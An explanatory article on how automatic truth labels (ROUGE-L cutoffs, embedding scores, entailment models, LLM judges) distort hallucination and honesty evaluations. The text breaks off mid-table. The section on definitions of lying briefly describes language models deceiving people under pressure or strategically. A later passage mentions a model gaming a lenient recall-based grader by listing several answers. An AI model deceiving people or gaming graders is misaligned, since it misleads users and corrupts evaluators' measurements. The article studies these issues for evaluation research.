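# How automated truth labels shape the results of honesty and hallucination evaluations

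## How an answer gets labelled true or false

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent, confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Related research examines lying, where a model asserts something that contradicts what it believes. Both fields measure how often models do these things and build detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be false or deceptive.

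Every honesty or hallucination evaluation must label each answer as correct or false, or as honest or deceptive. In most studies, software does this instead of people. A labeler is any automatic rule or model that marks an answer as correct or false (some papers call it a "correctness function"). Labelers make mistakes, which affect the hallucination rates and detector scores that papers report.

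### One question from start to finish

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes the example question "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" The question is typical of the datasets used in hallucination studies, such as *TriviaQA*, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered from trivia enthusiasts. Each question comes with a reference answer, which the dataset stores as correct. For the fado question, the reference answer is "Portugal".

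The model under test, here LLaMA 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, then answers "Portugal." Farquhar and colleagues set the sampling temperature low for this main answer, so that the model usually picks the most likely words and the answer can represent its best attempt.

Farquhar and colleagues use GPT-4 as a judge, which is a language model prompted to label another model's answer. The judge receives the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and has to reply yes or no on whether the two answers mean the same thing. A yes becomes the label "correct" and a no becomes "false". Other studies replace the judge with a formula that scores how similar the answer's wording is to the expected answer, and count answers scoring below a cutoff as false.

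The detector works separately and does not use the reference answer. Semantic entropy, the detector this paper proposes, samples ten more replies to the same question from the model, with more randomness, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's probability. The printed replies to the fado question all name Portugal, so they form a single group with p = 1, the entropy is 0, and the detector predicts no hallucination. If the replies had split evenly between Portugal and Spain, the entropy would have been about 0.69.

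Farquhar and colleagues repeated the procedure on 400 test questions from each of five datasets, with six models, to check whether the answers labelled false had higher entropy. They summarise the result as an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers.

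### Why software does the labeling

Testing six models on five datasets, with 400 questions from each, produces 12,000 answers to label, not counting any needed for training. Human labeling is done on a much smaller scale. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) has human labels for 450 answers, each labeled by four annotators, and *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) has them for 200. Every new model also produces new answers that need their own labels, but the reference answers can be reused, and software can compare any number of new answers with them.

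The expense of human evaluation helped determine which tasks researchers test on. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, used question answering partly because it offers a ground truth without the human evaluation that a task like summarisation needs. It used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a given passage. It counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a cutoff, and reported AUROC, following earlier work on uncertainty. The 2024 *Nature* paper kept this design but used GPT-4 to judge sentence-length answers, because a full sentence shares too few words with a one-word reference for an overlap score to work.

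Later papers adopted the arrangement mostly unchanged. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) says its evaluation follows "established protocols" and names both semantic entropy papers among them. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) calls it the current standard and lists the evaluation methods of fourteen papers. Eleven of them tested on question answering, and the list gives an automatic labeler for all eleven.

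Researchers also use the labels to train some detectors. A probe, for example, learns from labeled examples of a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Farquhar and colleagues included a probe as a baseline. It fits a logistic regression to the model's final hidden state to predict whether the answer was correct, meaning that the labeler accepted it. Semantic entropy needs labels only for testing.

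Wrong labels in the test set distort the measurement of a detector's performance. If they are in the training set, they change the detector itself, and a test that uses the same labeler may not reveal the change.

### Four properties behind one label

The label "false" can stand for at least four properties of an answer: it is untrue, it is unsupported by the reference (some part of it does not follow from the stored answer), it contradicts what the model believes, or it is intended to mislead. Each of the following replies to the fado question has a different combination of these properties.

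| Answer | Situation | Untrue | Unsupported by "Portugal" | Contrary to belief | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spain." | The model picked up a mistake in training and answers sincerely | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon." | The model adds a true detail | no | yes | no | no |
| "Spain." | The model believes it is Portugal, but a user has asked it to play a contestant who is always wrong | yes | yes | yes | no |
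| "Spain has a famous musical tradition." | The model is helping one quiz team and says this so that the other team writes down Spain | no | yes | no | yes |

The first and third answers are the same word, so a labeler that only compares an answer with the reference must give them the same label, even though one model was mistaken and the other was playing a part. The Lisbon answer's label depends on how literally a judge interprets "means the same".

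*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three properties. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods, as in the first row of the table. Conversely, a model that wrongly believed fado to be Spanish and answered "Portugal" to trick someone would be making a true statement dishonestly. The paper recommends holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, partly because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something.

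People can mistake a model's accuracy score for a measure of its honesty. A question-answering test rewards a model for knowing more, but a model that knows more can still say what it does not believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often make this mistake. On their own test, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Measuring honesty requires more than one answer from the same model. They infer its belief from what it says consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, then compare that with what it says under pressure.

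Researchers disagree about which cases in the table count as lies. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the listener accept it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require only that the statement be false and that the model believe it to be false, though they note that everyday usage typically adds an intent to deceive. The quiz contestant's "Spain" is not a lie by Ren and colleagues' definition, but it is by Cooney, Africa and Irving's, provided that the role has not changed what the model believes. The remark about Spain's musical tradition is not a lie by either definition, because it is true and the model believes it. It is close to what Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause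 a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They distinguish this from being incorrect, hallucinating, and saying known falsehoods without deceptive intent.

Even when a study concerns only untrue answers, a single "false" label can cover errors with different causes. Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary and change when the model runs again with a different random seed. They distinguish these from misconceptions absorbed in training and from lies told in pursuit of a reward. A model that has firmly learned the wrong answer "Spain" will give it ten times out of ten, for an entropy of 0. The labeler correctly marks the answer false, and the test counts it against the detector, which was never meant to catch this kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound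 on how well semantic entropy finds confabulations. That is reasonable given the mixture of errors, but it assumes that the labels are right.

### Counting mistakes and agreement

Hallucination detection aims to find false answers, so "positive" means labelled false. A false positive is a correct answer labelled false, and a false negative is a false answer labelled correct. For example, a labeler checking for untrue answers produces a false positive if it rejects "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon" and a false negative if it accepts "Spain". The false-positive rate is the share of all correct answers that the labeler marks false, and the false-negative rate is the share of all false answers that it marks correct. Both rates depend on which property the study measures. In a study of whether answers stay within the reference, rejecting the Lisbon answer would be correct.

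AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks answers. It is the probability that a random false answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, and with a handful of answers it is easy to count. Suppose a detector gives two correct answers the scores 0.1 and 0.6, and two false answers the scores 0.4 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a false answer with a correct one:

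- 0.4 against 0.1: the false answer scores higher.
- 0.4 against 0.6: the false answer scores lower.
- 0.9 against 0.1: the false answer scores higher.
- 0.9 against 0.6: the false answer scores higher.

The detector gets three pairs of four right, an AUROC of 0.75. A tie would count as half. Only the order matters, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, and nobody has to choose a score above which the detector raises an alarm. (Kuhn and colleagues' sentence defining AUROC has correct and incorrect answers the wrong way round.)

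The AUROC calculation treats the labels as correct. For this reason, Santilli and colleagues write the formula twice, once with the true correctness of each answer and once with the labeler's estimate. Studies normally have only the estimate. If the labeler in the example wrongly marks the correct answer with score 0.6 as false, one answer is labelled correct, at 0.1, and three are labelled false, all with higher scores. The AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1, although the detector has not changed.

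To find out how good a labeler is, researchers compare its labels with those of another labeler or a person. The obvious measure is the share of answers on which the two agree, but this can make them look much better than they are when most answers are correct. Suppose two labelers each call 90 of 100 answers correct and agree on 82. Each calls ten answers false, but only one of those answers is the same for both. If they had assigned their 90 "correct" labels at random, they would also be expected to agree on 82 answers, because both would say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

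Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

For the two labelers this gives (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

Human annotators do not reach a kappa of 1 either. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently check the same 300 answers for factual errors, and allowed them to look things up. The annotators agreed on 271 answers (90.3%). They labelled a large share of the answers false, so chance alone would have produced agreement on only about half, and kappa was 0.808.

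## Similarity scores and the cutoff that turns them into labels

Hallucination studies that label answers by their similarity to a reference answer often use ROUGE-L, a formula from a toolkit that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading automatic summaries.

### How ROUGE-L becomes a length limit

ROUGE-L is computed from the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose a question asks for the date of the American Declaration of Independence, the reference answer is "4 July 1776", and a model replies "It was adopted on 4 July, in 1776." The longest common subsequence is "4 July 1776", despite the extra "in".

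Precision is the share of the answer's words that belong to the subsequence, here 3 of 8. Recall is the share of the reference's words that belong to it, here 3 of 3. F1, the version that most papers use, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.375 × 1) / 1.375 ≈ 0.55.

With L for the length of the subsequence, n for the number of words in the answer and k for the number in the reference, precision is L/n, recall is L/k, and the formula simplifies to

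F1 = 2L / (n + k).

Trivia questions often have a one-word reference. If the answer contains that word, L and k are both 1 and the score is 2/(n + 1), whatever the other words are. For the fado question, "Portugal" scores 1, "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon" scores 2/6 ≈ 0.33, and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" scores 2/8 = 0.25. All three answers are correct, and their scores differ only because their lengths differ.

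A cutoff t therefore works as a word limit. An answer containing the one-word reference passes only if its length n is at most 2/t − 1 words. At a cutoff of 0.3 the limit is five words. At 0.5 it is three words if a tie passes and two if the score must exceed the cutoff. A 27-word answer passes only if the cutoff is lowered to about 0.07, and a 65-word answer only if it is lowered to about 0.03. The limit rises in proportion to the length of the reference. An answer that contains all k words of the reference in order can have up to k(2/t − 1) words, so a three-word date allows 17 words at 0.3 and nine at 0.5.

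A wrong answer can pass if it differs from a multi-word reference only in the important word. The answer "5 July 1776" shares two of its three words with the reference "4 July 1776", so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Both cutoffs accept this wrong date and reject the correct sentence about fado.

Sentence-length references make this worse, because a wrong answer can repeat most of the sentence. One question in Valjakka and colleagues' test set is about the original colour of Greek and Roman statues, and a reference answer is "Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues". The popular misconception, "Greek and Roman statues were left in plain white", shares six of its nine words with that answer and also scores 0.67.

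### The cutoffs that detector papers chose

Detector papers do not all use the same cutoff. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) describe two of the best-known detectors, both of which read a model's internal activations. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describe three more, which use the model's uncertainty or several sampled answers.

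The table gives their labeling rules as Valjakka and colleagues describe them, except for Aichberger and colleagues, whose rule comes from a similar list by Santilli and colleagues. The last column applies the formula above to an answer that contains a one-word reference.

| Paper | Rule for counting an answer as correct | Longest answer that passes on ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 5 words |
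| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L of at least 0.5; 0.3 and an entailment model as extra checks | 3 words |
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5, or sentence-embedding similarity above 0.5 | 2 words |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5; separately, sentence-embedding similarity above 0.9 | 2 words |
| Aichberger and colleagues | ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 (shared words in any order) at cutoffs from 0.1 to 1.0 | 19 words at 0.1, 1 word at 1.0 |
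| Farquhar and colleagues | GPT-4 as judge, for sentence-length answers | no fixed limit |

Secondary accounts of these rules conflict. For Qiu and Miikkulainen, Santilli and colleagues list cutoffs from 0.1 to 1.0 instead of 0.3, perhaps because one list records the main setting and the other a robustness check. For Farquhar and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues list a second labeler in addition to the judge, the word-overlap score of the SQuAD reading-comprehension dataset, with a cutoff of 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* attributes a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.3 to the same paper. Anyone repeating one of these experiments should take the cutoff from the original paper or its code, since changing it from 0.3 to 0.5 can change the label of a four-word answer.

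Such strict limits made more sense for the systems that came before chatbots. Santilli and colleagues explain that researchers first used overlap scores on question-answering systems trained on the dataset itself, which gave answers as short as the references. A chatbot that sees no examples tends to answer in full sentences. Adding a few sample questions with short answers to the prompt reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. A cutoff of 0.5 may therefore work well enough in one paper but mislabel many answers in another, depending on how the prompt asks for the answer.

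### Other similarity scores

Embedding scores are meant to compare meaning instead of spelling. A neural network such as BERT turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called a vector, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. BERTScore matches every word of the answer with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and reports the results as precision, recall and F1. SentenceBERT turns each text into one vector and measures the angle between the two vectors. BLEURT is a BERT model fine-tuned on human ratings of translations, so it outputs a rating directly.

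Unlike ROUGE-L, these scores can give credit for a synonym. But they can also score a wrong answer close to the right one if the two appear in similar contexts, as Spain and Portugal do. Length still matters. Most words in a long answer have no good match in a one-word reference, which lowers BERTScore's precision. BLEURT was trained on pairs of sentences, which are very different from a single word paired with a paragraph. All three scores also need a cutoff, and the scale gives little basis for choosing it. For SentenceBERT, Chen and colleagues used 0.9, while Santilli and colleagues tested both 0.9 and 0.4.

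Entailment models, also known as natural language inference (NLI) models, estimate the probability that one text follows from another. A researcher can use one as a labeler by accepting an answer if the probability that it follows from the reference reaches a cutoff such as 0.5. This method rejects "Spain" when the reference is "Portugal", but it also rejects answers that add true information, such as that Portugal's capital is Lisbon, because the reference does not imply it.

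Kuhn and colleagues, who used entailment to group sampled answers by meaning, point out that "Paris." does not entail "The capital of France is Paris." A name by itself is not a claim without the question it answers, so they put the question before both texts.

A simpler repair is to keep ROUGE-L's recall and drop its precision, so that the length of the answer has no effect. Santilli and colleagues use a cutoff of 1.0, which requires the answer to contain every word of the reference in order. "Fado is the national music of Portugal" then passes, but so does "Spain, Portugal or Greece", and they warn that a model could exploit this by listing several candidates. Recall also still gives low scores to correct answers in different words. For example, "JFK" scores 0 against "John F. Kennedy".

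### How well the scores agree with people

Valjakka and colleagues compared several of these scores with human labels on 900 answers. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal parts from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers, checking them against the reference and looking things up when the reference was not enough. An answer counted as false if any specific claim in it was wrong, even when the main point was right. This gave 401 false answers and 499 correct ones. The kappa of 0.808 reported above, based on a second annotator's 300 labels, measures how closely two careful people agree on this task.

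For each of the three models, Valjakka and colleagues tried every similarity cutoff from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with the human labels. A researcher without human labels could not choose a cutoff this way, so the results are an upper limit for the similarity scores. In the table, the ranges cover the three models and the error counts are totals.

| Labeler | Cutoff | Kappa with the human labels | Correct answers labelled false (of 499) | False answers labelled correct (of 401) |
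|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, best cutoff | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 48 | 197 |
| BERTScore, best cutoff | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 128 | 127 |
| Entailment model, best cutoff | 0.01 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 187 | 120 |
| Entailment model, usual cutoff | 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 468 | 6 |

Even with the best possible cutoff, ROUGE-L's kappa is only about half the second annotator's. When Valjakka and colleagues chose the cutoff on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third, kappa fell slightly, to between 0.35 and 0.47. They also tried METEOR, an overlap score that recognises synonyms, and BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other. With their best cutoffs, these scores had average kappas of 0.34 to 0.41, compared with 0.43 for ROUGE-L, so another similarity score of this kind would not have helped.

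The best ROUGE-L cutoffs are so low because the correct answers are long. The models were not told to be brief, and 140 answers that both annotators accepted had a median length of 51 words. If the reference is one word, a 51-word answer that contains it scores 2/52 ≈ 0.04. Only a cutoff near zero accepts such answers, and the best cutoff was lowest, at 0.03, for Mistral-7B, which wrote the longest ones.

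But at cutoffs that low, one shared word can be enough to pass. It is enough at 0.07 if the answer and the reference total no more than 28 words, and at 0.03 if they total no more than 66. If the reference has several words, the shared word can be "the" or "of". "Fado is the national music of Spain, the neighbour of Portugal" scores 0.17 and counts as correct, as does an answer that names the right country and then adds an invented date. This is why four fifths of ROUGE-L's errors at its best cutoffs are false negatives, and why about half of all false answers pass.

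The usual cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5 produce the reverse pattern on long answers, because they reject correct ones. Trimming the answers to the essentials would not prevent this. When Valjakka and colleagues cut the 140 accepted answers down to the part that answered the question, the median length was still 12 words, which scores about 0.15 against a one-word reference.

They report no kappa for 0.3 or 0.5, but their search covered both values, so neither can agree with the human labels better than the cutoffs in the table. *The Illusion of Progress* measured ROUGE-L's agreement with people at a cutoff of 0.3 and found it was 0.142, although the sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and a judge disagreed.

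Truncated answers make ROUGE-L look somewhat worse in this data than it would elsewhere. The three models could write at most 96 or 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and 258 of the 900 answers break off partway through. ROUGE-L's kappa was 0.25 on these answers and 0.45 on the complete ones. The second annotator's kappa on the complete answers was 0.83, so most of the gap between ROUGE-L and a person remains even without the truncated answers.

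At its usual cutoff, the entailment model labelled 94% of the correct answers false. It caught nearly every false answer, but only because it rejected nearly every answer. Two of the problems described above probably combined to cause this. The model received the bare reference as its first text, and "Portugal" entails little on its own. Most answers also contained additions that no short reference could support. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01, the smallest nonzero value in the search, raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40.

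### When the best cutoff moves

Santilli and colleagues studied the choice of cutoff more directly, using their 450 human-labelled answers. The questions were drawn equally from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the answers and was instructed to use one brief but complete sentence. When the reference is a single word, a correct reply longer than five words falls below a cutoff of 0.3. Few complete sentences are that short, so even this cutoff would exclude most correct replies to such questions.

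Their annotators decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The labels that best matched those decisions came from a judge that used another language model and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. ROUGE-L recall with a cutoff of 1.0 came next. Most of the other overlap and embedding scores matched the decisions poorly, and some showed no agreement.

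A badly placed cutoff can bring a labeler's kappa close to 0 even if the underlying score ranks the answers quite well. If the cutoff is above or below nearly all the scores, nearly every answer gets the same label. A labeler that calls every answer false has a kappa of 0, however many of the answers really are false.

Santilli and colleagues found that agreement for ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT changed sharply with the cutoff, and that the best cutoff depended on the dataset and on how wordy the answers were. A cutoff tuned on one dataset or model may therefore fail on another. For BERTScore, for example, they chose 0.8 as the value closest to their annotators' labels, while Valjakka and colleagues found best values of 0.84 and 0.85. Many answers have BERTScores within a narrow range, so a small change in the cutoff can change many labels. For Llama-3-8B, moving the cutoff between 0.85 and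 0.86 lowered kappa from 0.39 to 0.32. ROUGE-L recall and AlignScore were much less sensitive to the cutoff.

ROUGE-L recall did well, but it might rank lower under a stricter check of the facts. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to accept extra detail as long as it did not change the meaning, and not to use their own knowledge or look anything up. An answer with the right name and a false date could count as correct under these instructions, whereas Valjakka and colleagues would have labelled it false. Recall ignores extra words, so it fits the instructions from Santilli and colleagues far better than the stricter standard.

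### Different tasks, different winners

Both of those studies use questions with short references. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, including conversations in which a model must base its reply on a supplied passage. It compares six labelers with existing human or dataset labels on five sets of responses. The six include a version of BERTScore that compares the response with the supplied passage, but not ROUGE-L.

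Its results depended heavily on the data. Kulkarni and colleagues measured it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which needs no cutoff and for which they give 0.50 as the chance level. It reached 0.83 on one set of question-answering responses and only 0.43 on a set of conversations. An entailment-based method that generates questions from the response and answers them from the passage ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. The judge was the steadiest of the single labelers, with an average F1 of 0.74 where guessing would give 0.50 to 0.56. (The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but the model was the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

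Kulkarni and colleagues converted the continuous scores into labels, choosing the cutoff with the highest F1 for each score. On one of the conversation sets, this BERTScore labeler called all but one of 3,805 responses hallucinated. Its F1 was still fairly high, at 0.74, because people had also labelled about 82% of those responses hallucinated. Its kappa would have been about 0. Tuning a cutoff on human labels therefore doesn't prevent this failure if the metric rewards choosing the majority label. This case is extreme because the responses came from older models, such as GPT-2, that made things up most of the time, but the same problem exists wherever one label dominates.

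Kulkarni and colleagues also scored new responses from 37 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, without human labels. On TruthfulQA, the BERTScore labeler and the judge showed opposite trends as models grew larger. The Gemma models did badly on BERTScore and well with the judge. When the researchers read the responses, they found that these models often declined to answer, and a refusal has little in common with any reference answer but contains no false claim.

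## What counts as false: untrue answers, unsupported answers and refusals

The disagreements over the Gemma models' refusals and over correct answers that add a true detail are both about what "false" means. A better cutoff can't settle either one, because researchers first have to decide what their label should mean.

### Two criteria for a false answer

Valjakka and colleagues precisely define two of the meanings of "false" described earlier. They call the criterion for unsupported answers reference faithfulness and the criterion for untrue answers factual correctness.

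They write each criterion as a function that returns 1 for a false answer and 0 otherwise. Let a be the answer, R the set of reference answers and claims(a) the separate factual claims in a. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim c, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. Then

y<sub>faith</sub>(a, R) = 1{∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊭ c}

y<sub>fact</sub>(a, R) = 1{∃c ∈ claims(a): R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))}

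Under the first criterion, an answer is false if it makes at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the second, it is false if it makes at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or that is both checkable and untrue. Checkable claims are those that give specifics, such as names, dates, numbers and places, so a vague remark is false under the second criterion only if it conflicts with the reference.

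Four answers to the fado question, whose reference is "Portugal", show where the criteria differ.

| Answer | Kind of answer | y<sub>faith</sub> | y<sub>fact</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Portugal." | correct core alone | 0 | 0 |
| "Portugal, whose capital is Porto." | correct core, false detail | 1 | 1 |
| "Spain." | wrong core | 1 | 1 |
| "Portugal, whose capital is Lisbon." | correct core, true addition | 1 | 0 |

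Faithfulness rejects both answers about capitals, while factual correctness rejects only the one about Porto. The criteria therefore differ only on the last answer.

If the reference is true, labelling answers by faithfulness instead of factuality can only add to the answers counted as false. A true reference cannot support an untrue claim, so every answer with y<sub>fact</sub> = 1 also has y<sub>faith</sub> = 1. In a study of factual correctness, each added answer is a false positive. Longer answers make these more likely, because a one-word reference supports only one claim and every further claim may go beyond it.

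Factual correctness is a strict standard because the label doesn't record how serious an error is. Someone who only wanted the name of the country might call the Porto answer correct.

Valjakka and colleagues class the labeling rules of the best-known detector papers, including Farquhar and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, as faithfulness rules, because they all compare an answer with the reference and none checks facts separately. The classification fits the GPT-4 judge better than it fits ROUGE-L. At a very low cutoff, ROUGE-L accepts many unsupported additions, both true and false, so its labels don't closely follow either faithfulness or factual correctness. For a separate test on paragraph-length biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 split the text into claims and then marked each claim true or false by hand, which is much closer to judging factual correctness.

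### Seven judges under two sets of instructions

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the criterion matters by giving seven judges the 900 human-labelled answers described earlier with different instructions each time. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and it barred the use of outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt allowed information missing from the reference unless it was false, and it included a short series of yes-or-no questions for choosing the label.

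The table shows the results for Mistral-7B's 300 answers, which were the longest. The human annotator labelled 51% of them false. The percentages in the last two columns follow from the published error counts.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | Labelled false, faithfulness prompt | Labelled false, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 0.619 | 99% | 59% |
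| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 0.626 | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 0.601 | 69% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 54% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 0.496 | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 0.428 | 71% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 0.218 | 58% | 13% |

With the faithfulness prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of the 147 correct answers false. A paper that used these labels would report that Mistral-7B hallucinates 99% of the time. With the other prompt, the same judge's labels would give a rate of 59% for the same answers.

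The kappa of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. It was already 0.693 with the faithfulness prompt, so the model must have accepted most true additions even though it was instructed to reject them. GPT-5.4 may have followed those instructions more literally. The human labels follow the factual-correctness criterion, so GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.021 shows that its labels are poor measures of factual correctness, but not that it is a poor judge. When a prompt is ambiguous, the criterion applied depends on the model, and Valjakka and colleagues don't identify why these two interpreted the same instructions so differently. They also leave a comparison with human faithfulness labels to future work.

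Besides using a different criterion, the second prompt is longer and has the series of questions. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts for GPT-5-mini, one for faithfulness with a series of questions and one for factual correctness in a few plain sentences. The key sentence of the short factual correctness prompt was "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." They ran all four prompts on the 900 answers.

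| Prompt for GPT-5-mini | Kappa | Correct answers labelled false (of 499) | False answers labelled correct (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness, with questions | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness, short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness, with questions | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the criterion changed about a third of the labels, regardless of prompt format. Changing the format changed 4% of the labels under factual correctness and 10% under faithfulness, where the longer prompt reduced agreement. An even longer factual-correctness prompt that covered more special cases did not consistently improve results for any of the hosted judges. Nearly all of the improvement came from the criterion, which can be stated in one sentence.

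With this improvement, the number of false answers that GPT-5-mini accepted also rose, from 13 to between 60 and 67. A judge that rejects everything beyond the reference will also reject most falsehoods, without having to identify them as false. When judging factual correctness, it has to identify the false details itself.

In a further experiment, Valjakka and colleagues tested directly whether additions cause the false positives. They used the 140 accepted answers mentioned earlier and shortened versions that GPT-5.6 Sol had made only by deleting words. Human checkers who could not see the labels compared the two versions, and the researchers dropped two answers whose shortened versions had lost the core of the original. GPT-5-mini then judged both versions of the remaining 138 with the faithfulness prompt.

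The judge labelled 73 of the full answers false (52.9%), but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening changed the label from false to correct for 45 answers and from correct to false for four. One of the 45 stated that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference answer was "Melbourne", and the judge labelled the answer correct only after the part about Victoria was removed.

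Additions therefore explain more than half of these false positives. They may also explain some of the remaining 32, because the people checking the cuts only had to confirm that the core was intact, so some shortened answers may still have contained extra material.

Llama-3-8B is the exception to the general pattern. With the factual-correctness prompt, its agreement with people rose on Gemma's answers but fell on Mistral's and on its own. Over all 900 answers, it accepted 260 of the 401 false ones, up from 108 with the faithfulness prompt. Like every other judge, it had passed a check with six simple made-up cases, so it could apply the rule when the facts were easy. Valjakka and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of small models on realistic answers. A likely reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the knowledge needed to detect another small model's mistakes, so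 using it to judge factual correctness can produce worse labels even though that is the better criterion.

### When faithfulness is the right target

Some tasks call for faithfulness to a source. People may read a summary without ever opening the original document. If a summary of a company's annual report includes a founding year that the report does not give, readers will wrongly believe that the year comes from the report, even if it is correct. The same applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and a model answers from them. Users often need to trace each claim to a source, and they cannot do this when a claim comes from the model's memory, even if it is true.

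These tasks also provide a much better R. A report or a set of retrieved passages contains enough to support a full answer, so a writer can be both informative and faithful. When a dataset stores only one word per question, a faithful answer can hardly be longer than that word, so it can't also be informative.

Summarization researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Valjakka and colleagues stress that "extrinsic" does not mean "untrue". The remarks about Lisbon and Porto are both extrinsic, but only the one about Lisbon is true.

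### Three ways to label "I don't know"

An abstention is an answer that declines to commit. Taken literally, both formulas return 0 for it, since "I don't know" makes no claim about fado that could be unsupported or untrue. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators likewise did not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination. In practice, many labelers count abstentions as false. "I don't know" shares no words with "Portugal", so it scores 0 on ROUGE-L, and a judge that compares the meanings of the two should label it a mismatch.

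Studies that address the matter openly have made different choices:

- In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge sorts answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and the researchers then count refusals as hallucinations. They treat the human labels in the same way.
- Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, train a detector on the internal activations of some models and test it on others. They label an answer truthful if it matches the reference in meaning or explicitly abstains.
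- SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, has a third grade for questions that the model did not attempt.

Suppose two copies of the same model answer the same 100 questions, and both are unsure about 40 of them. The abstaining copy says "I don't know" to those 40. The guessing copy answers them anyway and gets 10 right.

| | Abstaining copy | Guessing copy | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
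| Correct answers | 50 | 60 | |
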